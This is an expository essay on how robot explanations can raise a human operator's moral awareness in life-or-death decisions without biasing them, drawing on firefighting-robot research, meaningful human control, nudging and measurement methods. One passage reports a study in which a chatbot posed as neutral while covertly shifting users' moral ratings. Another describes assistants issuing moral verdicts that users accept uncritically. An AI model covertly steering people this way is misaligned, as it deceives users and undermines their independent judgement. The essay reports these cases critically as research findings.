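# Robot explanations that raise an operator's moral awareness without biasing the decision

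## What is asked of a robot whose operator must make the moral decision?

Some robots work in places where a decision can lead to someone's death, and a human operator has to make that decision. The operator supervises the robot, usually from a distance, and is responsible for what they both do. The operator learns about the situation mostly through the robot's camera images, sensor readings and, in newer designs, explanations in words and pictures. Researchers who design these explanations want them to make the operator notice what is morally at stake while leaving the choice to the operator. These aims can conflict, because whatever makes a person notice a danger may also push them to avoid it.

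A firefighting robot finds a critically injured victim in a burning office building. The building can resist collapse for 40 more minutes, and the temperature is above the safety threshold, which is tied to the point at which materials in the building ignite by themselves. Someone must decide whether to send in firefighters, who may die there, or keep them out and risk the victim's death. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, presented volunteers with decisions of this kind in a simulation modelled on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade and its real firefighting robot. The simulation starts at 150 minutes to collapse, and the temperature passes the threshold when 50 minutes remain. Entry after that point can still be safe if the robot has put out at least one of the big fires.

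### Who does what

In real fire services, the question of who decides hardly arises yet, because humans look at the robots' pictures and decide. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) describes robots that firefighters mostly drive by remote control into buildings too dangerous for people. The robots carry thermal and ordinary cameras, laser scanners, sensors for heat and explosion danger, a fire hose and a water shield. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) finds that in high-stakes work generally, people often still use AI as a tool under their direct control. But remote control puts a heavy load on the operator, so researchers want robots that do more by themselves.

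In the design Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman proposed in 2024, the robot explores and extinguishes fires on its own. When a decision comes up, it estimates the situation's moral sensitivity, or how much is morally at stake. The robot allocates the decision to the operator if the estimate is high and keeps it if the estimate is low. The operator can change this allocation at any moment and take over a decision the robot had kept. Four kinds of decision came up in the 2025 simulation: whether to keep searching for victims or switch to containing the fire, whether to extinguish or evacuate first when the robot finds someone mildly injured in a burning office, whether to send firefighters in to locate the fire's source, and whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim.

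Decisions are divided this way because robots have no legal standing, so a human has to answer for those that affect people's welfare or rights. The robot should handle the rest for them. Verhagen and colleagues also list three drawbacks: the operator no longer makes all the decisions, reading the robot's explanations takes time, and an operator with too much or too little to do may miss a moral decision that the robot should have handed over.

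The robot has to explain why it allocated a decision as it did, what it is doing with the decisions it kept, and the moral context. In the fire, it might explain that 40 minutes remain, that the temperature is above the threshold, that the victim may die without help and that the firefighters may not get out. If it made a recommendation, it would instead tell the operator whether to send the firefighters in. Adding reasons to a recommendation does not make it an explanation in this sense, because the operator still starts from the robot's answer and decides whether to accept it, rather than working out an answer independently. In practice the distinction is less clear, and where informing becomes biasing is a separate question. A robot that lists only the ways in which firefighters could die, for example, has more or less told the operator what to do.

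### Moral awareness

The idea that people have to notice a moral problem before they can solve it comes from psychology. The American psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components. A person has to perceive that a situation has a moral side, judge which course of action is right, want to follow it more than they want other things, and have the persistence to carry it out. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, uses a slightly modified version that calls the first step moral awareness. Failure at any of the four spoils the result, but an operator who fails at the first, unlike one who judges badly, does not know that there was a judgement to make.

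In Rest's account, this first step includes interpreting the situation, putting oneself in the place of the people affected, imagining chains of cause and effect, and seeing which responses are possible. The operator at the fire must picture both the victim and the firefighters on a staircase half an hour from now, and realise that keeping the firefighters outside is also a choice. Rest called this ability moral sensitivity, but robotics researchers use the same phrase for a property of the situation.

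Research on ethics in organisations uses a tighter definition of moral awareness, which goes back to the management scholar Scott Reynolds. *Implicit Theories and Issue Characteristics as Determinants of Moral Awareness and Intentions* gives it as the ability to recognise that a situation "can legitimately be considered from a moral point of view". Under this definition, two operators may both be aware that lives depend on the decision, yet one sends the firefighters in and the other keeps them out. Because awareness is separate from reaching the right answer, a robot could, at least in principle, raise an operator's awareness without steering the decision.

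People also differ in what makes them notice a moral issue. Reynolds found in two studies that managers who think about ethics in terms of rules recognised a moral issue both when there was harm and when someone broke a norm of behaviour, while managers who think in terms of outcomes responded only to harm. The result applies loosely at best to firefighters, but it suggests that the same explanation could alert one operator and not another. If a robot reported that a rescue would break the fire service's rules on entry, an operator who thinks in terms of rules might see a moral issue, while one who thinks in terms of outcomes might see only a procedural one.

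*Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) applies part of the psychologist Robert Sternberg's model of ethical reasoning to teams of humans and machines. In this part of the model, a person recognises that there is a situation to respond to, identifies its moral dimensions, and decides whether these are significant enough to deserve moral thought. The paper calls this work moral supervision and treats it as a job that a team can assign to a human or a machine. Judging significance matters in practice because nearly everything at a fire affects someone's welfare, and an operator who deliberated at every doorway would be too slow to save anyone.

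A team with a robot has its own reason to put noticing moral decisions first. If the operator overlooks one, the robot moves on to the next office while time runs down, and the team has in effect decided to leave the victim, although no person made that decision. Van der Waa and colleagues say that the machine then makes such missed decisions implicitly.

### Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

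Putting a human in charge does not take care of all this, as the debate on autonomous weapons shows. The campaign organisation Article 36 put forward the principle of meaningful human control, which holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The principle was widely accepted but barely defined. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls nothing that matters. Real causal influence is not enough either if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not know what the system can do.

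They propose two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A firefighting robot meets this condition to the extent that its behaviour changes when the temperature rises, or when the fire service gives more weight to the safety of its crews. The second, tracing, is that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, divides tracing into three requirements: there is at least one such human, they have the mental and physical capacities that the role calls for, and they are adequately aware of their controlling role and their own responsibility. Moral awareness is therefore necessary for tracing. An operator who does not realise that the decision about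 the victim is theirs fails the third requirement, even if they are able to override the robot.

When these conditions fail, there can be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Suppose the robot's screen shows only that a rescue is possible, the operator approves, and two firefighters die when the building collapses. The robot cannot be held responsible, the programmers never saw the building, and the screen gave the operator no grounds to refuse. Veluwenkamp argues that an overseer who lacks the information to assess a system's recommendation also lacks the knowledge to judge when to intervene, so it is not appropriate to hold them responsible for intervening or not.

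Some philosophers deny that machines create responsibility gaps, and others doubt that such gaps are bad in themselves. The case for explaining things to the operator holds either way. If the operator is responsible whatever happens, it is even more unfair to leave them uninformed.

In the 2025 paper, Verhagen and colleagues use philosophical work on the knowledge that responsibility requires to identify what the operator needs to know. The operator should be aware that the robot's behaviour traces back to them, and that they are in control and responsible for the outcomes. They should also understand the probable consequences and moral significance of their actions. Tracing also requires some technical understanding of the robot's capabilities. At the fire, the operator needs to know how much time is left, what may happen to the victim and the crew under each option, what the robot can and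 cannot do about it, and that nobody else will decide.

For their 2024 paper, the same researchers held a 90-minute online discussion with five experts on meaningful human control about operators who are unaware of what is at stake. All five thought it matters a great deal why the operator is unaware. One held that there is no meaningful human control if the operator had no means of becoming aware. Another asked whether responsibility then falls to the designer or to nobody. One conversation with five specialists can't settle the question, but their answers shift attention from how attentive the operator was to what information the robot provided.

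A dispute about tracking also affects how much explanations have to do. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action; a motivating reason is the belief and desire that actually move someone. A person who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe that it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons, and that this causes trouble for anyone who thinks, as many consequentialists do, that such reasons are the same for everybody, because a system's response to them then cannot single out the person who is responsible. Verhagen and colleagues infer that one could argue for measuring tracing alone. Meaningful human control would then depend almost entirely on what the operator knows and understands, and an operator outside the building gets most of that from the robot.

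### Four ways of dividing the moral work

Van der Waa and colleagues present four possible divisions of labour as team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who does what in a team, with the requirements and drawbacks of each.

| Pattern | Who watches for moral decisions | Who decides | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | The human, who also supervises the task itself | The human | Too much or too little to do, so the human misses decisions; the human may become a scapegoat |
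| Supported | The human | The human, after the machine explains the moral context | Too little to do, so the human misses decisions; the explanation may bias the human unintentionally and create a responsibility gap |
| Coactive | The machine, which calls in a human on standby | Human and machine jointly | The handover may take too long; handover, explanation and joint deciding may bias the human |
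| Autonomous | The machine | The machine, using values that it received from humans beforehand | Impossible with the technology of 2020; human values may resist adequate elicitation |

When the human makes every moral decision, they have to follow both the task and its moral implications. In one of the paper's two scenarios, drones carry out surveillance and may profile or warn people on the ground. As the number of drones grows, the operator loses track, and the team profiles and warns too often or too rarely. The human is still responsible for every decision they missed, which is presumably what the warning about scapegoats refers to.

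The supported pattern frees the human from supervising the task. But someone who has not followed the work does not know enough to make the moral decision, so the robot has to explain the moral context when the human steps in. The robot therefore needs to know enough about morality to pick out what is worth explaining, but it does not need to know enough to make the decision.

In one example, a patient's welfare is threatened by a complication, and the surgeon interrupts a surgical robot to treat the complication. The robot has a record of the patient's earlier decision about quality of life, and treatment could reduce that quality enough to violate the decision. The robot therefore repeats the decision and explains how the available options would reduce quality of life. The surgeon, who might otherwise have treated the complication by instinct, can now weigh the patient's welfare against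 the patient's wishes.

This is hard to fault as a case of raising moral awareness, because the surgeon was about to overlook something that mattered and the robot brought it up. But the robot speaks just as the surgeon is about to treat, and it presents the case against treatment by listing the options' downsides for the patient. One can reply that the surgeon already has the benefits of treatment in mind and needs to hear only the downsides. That reply holds only if the robot would speak just as readily when a surgeon was about to abandon an operation that the patient had wanted.

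Van der Waa and colleagues warn that the explanation in the supported pattern may unintentionally bias the human and so create a responsibility gap. They don't explain how bias would create the gap, but the theories of responsibility behind meaningful human control suggest an answer. According to these theories, a person controls an action only if they can recognise good reasons and act on them, which is why we excuse people under hypnosis or in the grip of an addiction. An operator whom a slanted message has pushed towards one option distantly resembles these cases. Veluwenkamp cites a test by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires that whatever produces a person's action would lead them to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on some of them in some circumstances. Most biased operators would pass that test easily. So bias seems more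 likely to obscure the surgeon's responsibility than to remove it, because the surgeon still decided, but it is harder to say how much of the decision was their own.

The coactive pattern increases this worry because the machine recommends as well as explains, and the human relies on it for almost everything except the final choice. The human is busy with something else until the machine warns them, hands over the work and explains the moral context. The machine then takes part in the decision by ruling out options or suggesting ones consistent with good past outcomes. The 2024 firefighting design falls between the supported and coactive patterns. The robot watches for moral decisions while the operator checks its allocations, and the operator decides alone.

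Van der Waa and colleagues suggested that human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, should set requirements for explanations that allow unbiased and effective moral decisions. Researchers in machine ethics could then work out how to build a machine that meets them. Four years later, Verhagen and colleagues listed requirements for the firefighting robot, including that its explanations should raise the operator's moral awareness during supervision and should not bias the operator's decision-making. A prior requirement is that the robot can identify morally sensitive situations well enough.

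A workable ban on bias has to let the robot influence the decision by supplying relevant facts. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) takes a very strict view. It allows a machine to carry out a moral decision that humans made beforehand, as a guided torpedo does when it hits its target, but not to make one, and this excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the decision's outcome. Taken literally, this would prevent the firefighting robot from giving its operator relevant information. If the operator sends the crew in because the robot reports that 40 minutes remain, the robot has influenced the outcome, as it was meant to.

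### What European law asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, makes a related but weaker demand. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be enabled to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, in particular where the system provides information or recommendations for decisions that people take. The Act thus treats information and recommendations alike here, and it requires awareness of the bias but does not require the system to be free of it. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved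 the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including the dispatch of firefighters and other emergency services, and the later one is for AI in products covered by other EU safety law. It is unclear whether a robot that helps an operator decide about entering a burning building counts as dispatching anyone. The Act excludes military systems, so Article 14 does not cover the field in which the idea of meaningful human control began.

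## When does an explanation inform a decision, and when does it bias it?

Suppose the operator at the burning office decides to keep the firefighters outside, then sends them in after the robot reports a second victim in the same room. The robot's message caused the change, but we would not call the operator biased, because the number of people who may die is relevant to the decision. An operator who could not respond to that number would make worse decisions and be no freer.

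So an explanation can change a decision without biasing it. Suppose instead that the robot finds nobody new. It repeats its report on the first victim, this time in red letters with a close-up of her face, and the operator sends the crew in. The facts are the same, so the presentation must have changed the decision. Even this case isn't entirely clear. Perhaps the operator had been treating the victim as a dot on a floor plan until the picture made them realise that a person was dying. That realisation is part of moral awareness, but the robot showed no such picture of the firefighters, who could die too.

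One test is to suppose that the robot later withdraws its message. If it reports that the second victim was a hot radiator, an operator who changed their mind because of that victim has a reason to change it back. Red letters and a close-up can't turn out to be false, so no correction would cancel their effect. The test is incomplete because a robot can also bias an operator by giving only the true and relevant facts that favor one side. But it shows why philosophers who write about explanations care so much about reasons.

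### Giving reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person who decides with a machine's help should get the machine's reasons. In their example, a manager named Herbert hires staff with the help of software that ranks applicants. He has read the applications and put April, a Black woman, among his top three, but the software leaves her out without explanation. Herbert's reasons for choosing April are good but not conclusive. The software may be biased against her, or it may have found a pattern that he missed, for instance that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision is arbitrary whether he follows the software or overrules it.

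The argument, like the case for informing the operator, rests on the idea that responsibility requires knowledge. Someone who switches on a light and, through a combination of circumstances nobody could foresee, electrocutes a neighbour is not directly responsible for the harm. If Herbert follows software that secretly marks down Black women, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

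Baum and colleagues argue that software can improve a manager's decision only when it disagrees with him, which is also when he needs its reasons. Cases like April's therefore matter even if people and software mostly agree and such cases are rare. Likewise, if the firefighting robot's explanations never changed an operator's decision, they would not bias it, but they would also be useless.

Knowing the software's reasons lets Herbert find out where his assessment differs from its output. The difference may be over a fact, such as how much work experience April has, which he can check. Or it may be over how the facts should bear on the decision. In the paper's most elaborate case, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The software gives her degree no value because of the bribe and also counts the bribe as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks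 that a rich and well-connected family would be good for the company. Baum and colleagues hold that once he knows how the software treated the bribe, he can answer for either decision, so their view leaves the choice open even to someone who is likely to choose badly.

According to the paper, a good explanation gives the facts the system relied on, which way each one counted and how strongly, and any fact that cancelled or weakened another. It should include the system's mistakes, since a person can correct a false belief only if they see it. Telling Herbert only that April would have made the list without the bribe would help him less, because he wouldn't know whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled out Yale.

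All this applies to the fire too, with one complication. Herbert's software makes recommendations, while the firefighting robot is supposed to leave the decision to the operator. If the robot gave the direction and strength of every reason, the operator could add them up and work out the recommendation that the robot had withheld. The full recipe suits the robot's own output, which is its allocation of the decision. For the decision itself, the robot can report the facts and what each one bears on, and leave the weighing to the operator.

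*The Reasons of AI Systems* (Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, 2022) argues that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its reasons. The argument only requires a reason to be information that plays a certain role in producing the output, and the machine need not be aware of it.

### Nudges

A nudge changes what people do without forbidding anything or having to convince them. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who distinguish an Automatic System of instinctive reactions from a Reflective System of deliberate thought. They hold that nudges work by guiding the Automatic System. For example, customers lose fewer cards when a cash machine returns the card before it pays out the money, and hardly anyone thinks about why.

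In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin ask whether designers may build companion robots that nudge their owners into treating other people better. Such a robot might tap a parent on the shoulder when a child has been alone in front of the television for a long time, cross its arms and tilt its head in disapproval, or look disappointed when a child won't share a toy. Borenstein and Arkin expect robots to be good at this because a robot has a body and its designer can control its behaviour more precisely than one person can control another's. Arkin and colleagues were also testing the hypothesis that subtle cues from a robot influence people more than a lecture does.

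The designers of a firefighting robot choose which option comes first on the operator's screen, what appears in red, how loud the alarm is and what happens if the operator does nothing. Each of these choices can affect the decision without giving the operator a reason for it, even when the operator is outside the building and the robot can't influence them with gestures.

Borenstein and Arkin discuss two kinds of objection to nudging. One is that manipulating rational people fails to respect them, even when the motive is kind. The other is that people will misuse the technique, as some marketers and political campaigns already do. Nudging someone for the benefit of others raises a further difficulty, because it goes beyond paternalism (interfering with people for their own good), which is already controversial. A robot that nudges the operator would be doing this, since the lives at stake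 are those of the victim and the crew.

Still, a nudge can raise moral awareness without favouring an option. An alarm that sounds whenever the robot encounters a morally sensitive decision acts on the Automatic System, drawing the operator's attention without giving any reasons. It stays neutral as long as it sounds the same whichever way the operator is leaning.

Borenstein and Arkin describe robots whose nudges are off until the user turns them on, robots whose nudges are on until the user turns them off, and robots whose nudges the user can't turn off. They see the last design as the greatest threat to the user's freedom. But a fire service could reasonably insist on an alarm that the operator can't turn off if it only calls for attention, because the operator who most wants it off may be the one who is missing decisions. The same argument wouldn't justify a nudge towards one of the options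 that can't be turned off.

Transparency is a common defence of nudging. Calboli (2022) describes how scholars call for transparent nudges to protect people's ability to decide for themselves, and examines what this means for robots. Transparency probably helps an operator only partly, because someone who knows that the screen always puts the victim first still doesn't know how much this has influenced them or how much to correct for it.

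Reasons can also work as nudges, which is a problem for the reason-giving view. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) concludes from its experiments that reasoned justifications from AI models can shape people's moral judgements because a machine that reasons seems purely cognitive and unbiased. If so, an operator might defer to a list of reasons because it looks objective, without weighing the reasons themselves. One could test for this by giving some operators strong reasons and others weak ones. If both groups' judgements shifted by the same amount, the content of the reasons would have made no difference, and the robot would have been nudging them.

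### Can an explanation be neutral?

A sceptic will say that the distinction between informing a decision and biasing it fails because no explanation is neutral. The robot knows hundreds of facts about the building and can mention perhaps five. Whoever picks those five judges what matters morally, and so has already influenced the decision.

The premise is right, and Baum and colleagues more or less accept it. They note that people who explain things select what seems relevant, that too much information distracts, and that someone must therefore choose which reasons to give. They leave the question of how to choose to further research, including normative research into what ought to count.

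Selection can also do real damage. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) instructed a chatbot to act as a dialogue coach "with neutral position" while covertly pushing people's ratings of an immoral act up or down. To push them one way, the chatbot was to stress points such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and neglected alternatives. To push them the other way, it was to stress the pressure on the wrongdoer, what they could not have known and whether the harm could be undone. It was to do this through questions and comparisons, without judging the user. Nearly all of these points are legitimate in a moral discussion, and a user who checked them one by one might find nothing wrong.

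But it doesn't follow that all explanations are equally biased. The chatbot was instructed to push in a direction that depended on the user's first rating, and to choose considerations that fit. A fire service could instead decide, before any fire, that the robot will always report the gravest known risk and the main expected benefit of each option, whatever the operator is inclined to do. As another safeguard, Baum and colleagues suggest giving the most relevant reasons first and the rest on request. An operator who suspects that something is missing can then ask.

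A rule of this kind still involves a moral choice, but identifiable people made that choice openly and in advance, and they can defend or revise it. Giving no explanation wouldn't avoid the problem either. The operator would see the injured person on the floor through the robot's camera, but not the firefighters outside the building who might die.

### Should a robot that is right persuade?

A blunter objection to leaving the choice open is that if the robot has conclusive evidence that the rescue will succeed, and the operator is about to refuse it, respecting the operator's freedom means letting the victim die. It seems perverse to build a robot that could prevent that death and doesn't. Borenstein and Arkin themselves grant that nudging is arguably justified in some circumstances, since people are forgetful, distracted and sometimes irrational.

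The objection is largely correct about plain facts. If the robot has measured that a staircase is gone, it should report this as forcefully as the situation calls for, and an operator who then sends people up the stairs can't defend that choice as independent judgment. A forceful report is compatible with an unbiased decision here because it gives the operator a relevant fact.

The case is different when the robot is supposed to be right about whom to put at risk. Like Herbert, the operator can't tell when the robot is right and when it is wrong, and a persuasive technique that bypasses reasons works equally well either way. Designers could defend the technique only by showing that the robot decides better than the operator, and many moral decisions have no agreed answer to score either of them against. Two experienced fire officers may disagree about risking four firefighters for one victim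 without either being mistaken. If designers could show that the robot was reliably better, that would be an argument for letting it decide, not for having a human approve decisions they had not really made and then answer for them.

Persuasion may also weaken the judgement that the team relies on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations between people and AI assistants and describes clusters of conversations in which the assistant gives confident moral verdicts on users' partners or on public figures. Sometimes it tells users what to do instead of helping them clarify their own values. Users appear to come back for more verdicts and to accept them without reasoning independently. Chats about relationships differ greatly from decisions at a fire, and the paper describes a potential for harm without measuring what happened to the users. But an operator who got used to accepting verdicts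 would be little help when the robot was wrong.

*Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) proposes a gentler form of moral influence, in which robots nudge people towards the contemplative practices of Stoic ethics. Over time, these practices may help people extend their concern to others. Such a robot would influence what kind of decision-maker a person becomes without steering any particular decision. One can accept this proposal and still object to a robot that pushes an operator towards a specific rescue.

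### Even-handed between options, neutral between theories

People who call for a neutral explanation may want it to treat the options alike or to favour no particular theory of what makes an action right, and an explanation can do one without the other.

Verhagen and colleagues gave some volunteers an explanation that listed the potential good and bad consequences of both sending the firefighters in and keeping them out. This explanation is even-handed between the two options but not between moral theories, and the researchers don't claim that it is. They expected it to support moral awareness best because it aligns closely with utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall outcome for everyone affected.

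People care morally about many things besides outcomes. Suppose the operator has promised the victim, over the robot's loudspeaker, that help is coming, and the crew has agreed to enter only below a certain temperature. A list of consequences may leave out both the promise and the agreement, although many people would think them decisive. In the surgical case that van der Waa and colleagues describe, the most important thing the robot does is repeat the patient's own earlier decision, which matters whether or not following it leads to the best result.

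An explanation can also draw on several moral theories and still bias the decision. For example, a robot could mention a good outcome, a duty and a right that all favour the rescue, and nothing that counts against it.

An explanation probably can't be completely neutral between moral theories. Borenstein and Arkin point out that there are many theories and that the major ones conflict about what to do in particular situations. A designer can include duties, rights and promises alongside outcomes, but can't cover every theory adequately in five lines. It is easier to be even-handed between options, which means applying the same standard of relevance and the same style of presentation to both, even if one ends up with a longer list of points. If the building is about to collapse, listing two points for each side would make a hopeless rescue look like a close call.

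### How far did the operator move?

To find out whether an explanation informs or biases in practice, researchers need numbers. The simplest measure comes from studies in which a person makes an estimate, hears someone else's estimate and may then revise their own:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the operator thinks the building will stand for 60 minutes, the robot reports 40, and the operator settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 60) / (40 − 60), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the operator ignored the robot, and 1 means they adopted its figure. If the two agree from the start, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

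People usually move less than halfway from their own initial judgment towards an adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

None of these percentages shows bias, because taking advice generally improves judgement, as *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* notes in reviewing earlier work. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* adds that people gain less from advice than they could, and that one needs to know the best possible use of it before criticising theirs. A little statistics gives such a standard for the fire. If the operator's and the robot's errors are independent and neither tends to err in one direction,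 the most accurate combined estimate gives the robot this weight:

best weight = (operator's typical error)² / [(operator's typical error)² + (robot's typical error)²]

If the operator is typically off by 20 minutes and the robot by 10, the best weight for the robot's estimate is 400 / 500, or 0.8, and the operator should have moved to 44 minutes. They stopped at 50, so they moved too little. Only a weight well above 0.8 would suggest over-reliance.

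The moral decision has no such standard. Nobody can calculate how far an operator should move towards a robot's view on risking four lives for one, and a robot that makes no recommendation offers no advice to put into the formula. The weight of advice is therefore useful for the factual estimates behind the decision, such as the time left or the victim's chances.

A different measure captures the pull of a number that ought to carry little or no weight. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced it in 1995 in an experiment that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises. First, 53 students at Berkeley estimated 15 uncertain quantities. The researchers took a low and a high value from the spread of their answers, at the 15th and the 85th percentile, to use as anchors. Another 103 students first judged whether each quantity was higher or lower than one of these anchors and then gave their own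 estimate. The anchoring index compares the estimates of those who saw the high anchor with the estimates of those who saw the low one:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports an average of 0.49 for the 1995 experiment and 0.61 for its own online experiment. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which applies the same index to language models, reports that values between 0.4 and 0.6 are typical for people.

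Some of the movement behind the figure of 0.61 was sensible, because the hints in *Fooling with facts* usually gave people useful information about how large the quantity had been in the past. The index can't separate this movement from bias, so it measures bias cleanly only when the anchor carries no information. A study of experienced trial judges, described by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack in *Anchoring effect*, comes closer to that condition. The judges heard a computer science student, playing the prosecutor, demand either 34 or 12 months in prison. Those who heard the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. Dividing 8 by the 22 months between the demands gives an index of roughly 0.36, if we treat the difference in sentences as a difference between medians.

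A robot's explanation could shift an operator's estimates without changing their decisions. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found large anchoring effects on judgement but no difference in treatment choices between people given a low anchor and those given a high one. Researchers testing whether a robot biases decisions therefore have to measure the decisions themselves.

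### The mirrored test

The most direct way to do this is to give the same facts in two opposite versions. Half of the operators read about the victim first and the firefighters second, and the other half read the same sentences in the reverse order. Alternatively, one half learns that 8 in 10 such crews come out unharmed and the other half that 2 in 10 do not. Chance decides who gets which version. The measure is a subtraction:

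mirrored difference = share choosing option A in version 1 − share choosing option A in version 2

Suppose 62% of people send the crew in when the explanation mentions the victim first, and 48% do when it mentions the firefighters first. Both groups had the same facts, so the facts can't account for the 14-point difference. But with only 100 people in each group, the margin of error is also about 14 points, so the difference could just about be due to chance.

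The test's main weakness is that it can't detect what both versions leave out. If the robot never mentions that a second crew with better equipment is ten minutes away, reordering the remaining sentences may make no difference, and the explanation passes. An explanation that lists only consequences can pass too, because it omits the promise to the victim in either order. The test also can't detect a problem that both versions share, such as a close-up of the victim.

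Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. If some operators give extra weight to whatever comes first and others to whatever comes last, the share choosing each option may be the same under both orders, even though the order swayed nearly everyone. Researchers can check for this by giving each operator several similar decisions and varying the order of the information.

To catch omissions, someone has to draw up a fuller list of facts, ideally with the help of people who would argue for each option. If operators choose differently after seeing the fuller list than after seeing the robot's shorter one, the robot left out something they care about. This comparison doesn't show whether they are right to care about it, which is a moral question.

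### Did the operator notice more, or only raise more alarms?

Measuring moral awareness has a trap of its own. A robot could get an operator to catch every morally sensitive decision by making them treat everything as one. Counting the decisions they catch would then show a great success. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, avoids the trap by also counting false alarms. A hit here is a morally sensitive moment that the operator flags as one. A false alarm is an ordinary moment that they flag. The measure of how well they tell the two apart goes by the name d′, or "d-prime":

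d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, and −1.28 for 10%. An operator who flags moments at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so d′ is 0.

In an invented example, the team has to make 100 decisions during a shift, and 20 of them are morally sensitive.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Sensitive moments flagged (of 20) | Ordinary moments flagged (of 80) |
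|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 10 | 8 |
| Explanation X | 80% | 33% | 1.28 | 16 | about 26 |
| Explanation Y | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 16 | 8 |

Explanations X and Y both raise the hits from 50% to 80%, so they would look equally good in a study that counted only hits. But with X, the operator also flags about 26 ordinary moments, up from 8, and d′ doesn't change. X makes the operator more willing to raise an alarm but no better at telling which moments deserve one. With Y, false alarms don't increase, and d′ rises to 2.12.

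X may still be worth having. If a missed decision can lead to a death and a false alarm takes ten seconds, six more catches are worth 18 interruptions. But a fire service could get much the same effect by telling operators to be more cautious, and it would be wrong to credit the explanation with making them more perceptive.

Verhagen and colleagues came close to this kind of measurement. They counted a missed intervention when a volunteer left a highly sensitive decision to the robot, and an inefficient one when a volunteer took over a decision of low sensitivity. These resemble misses and false alarms, but they combined the two into a single rate of correct behaviour, which depends on how many of the decisions are sensitive. In the invented shift, X does not change how well the operator tells the moments apart, yet the operator is correct in 82 of the 100 moments without an explanation and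 in about 70 with X, which makes X look harmful. If 80 of the 100 moments were sensitive, the same ability would give figures of 58 and about 77, and X would look helpful.

To use the measure, someone has to determine which moments are morally sensitive, and people disagree about that. The formula assumes that the operator's impressions of sensitive and non-sensitive moments follow bell curves of equal width. Each operator also has to judge many moments, because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, and those rates are common when someone judges only a few.

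### One experiment for both demands

An experiment could test awareness and bias together in a simulation like the one Verhagen and colleagues built. It would need to measure both whether volunteers take over a decision and which option they then choose. Verhagen and colleagues recorded whether volunteers took over, but their analysis did not compare the options those volunteers chose.

The experiment would randomly assign operators to one of three groups. The first gets the robot's camera images and sensor readings but no explanation. The second also gets an explanation that begins with the victim, and the third gets the images, the readings and the same explanation, but beginning with the firefighters. All operators go through the same long series of moments, which a separate panel of firefighters has already sorted into morally sensitive and ordinary ones.

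The explanation has to appear at both morally sensitive and non-sensitive moments. If it appeared only at the sensitive ones, operators could flag a moment just because it came with an explanation, and d′ would rise sharply even if no one had noticed anything moral. The screen also shouldn't display the robot's own estimate of moral sensitivity, because operators could copy it. All the explanations in the 2025 study included this estimate.

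At each moment, operators first indicate whether they themselves need to make a moral decision. These responses give the hits, false alarms and d′. At some of the sensitive moments, the simulation then requires all operators to choose an option, including those who flagged nothing. Otherwise, only people who had noticed the problem would choose, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

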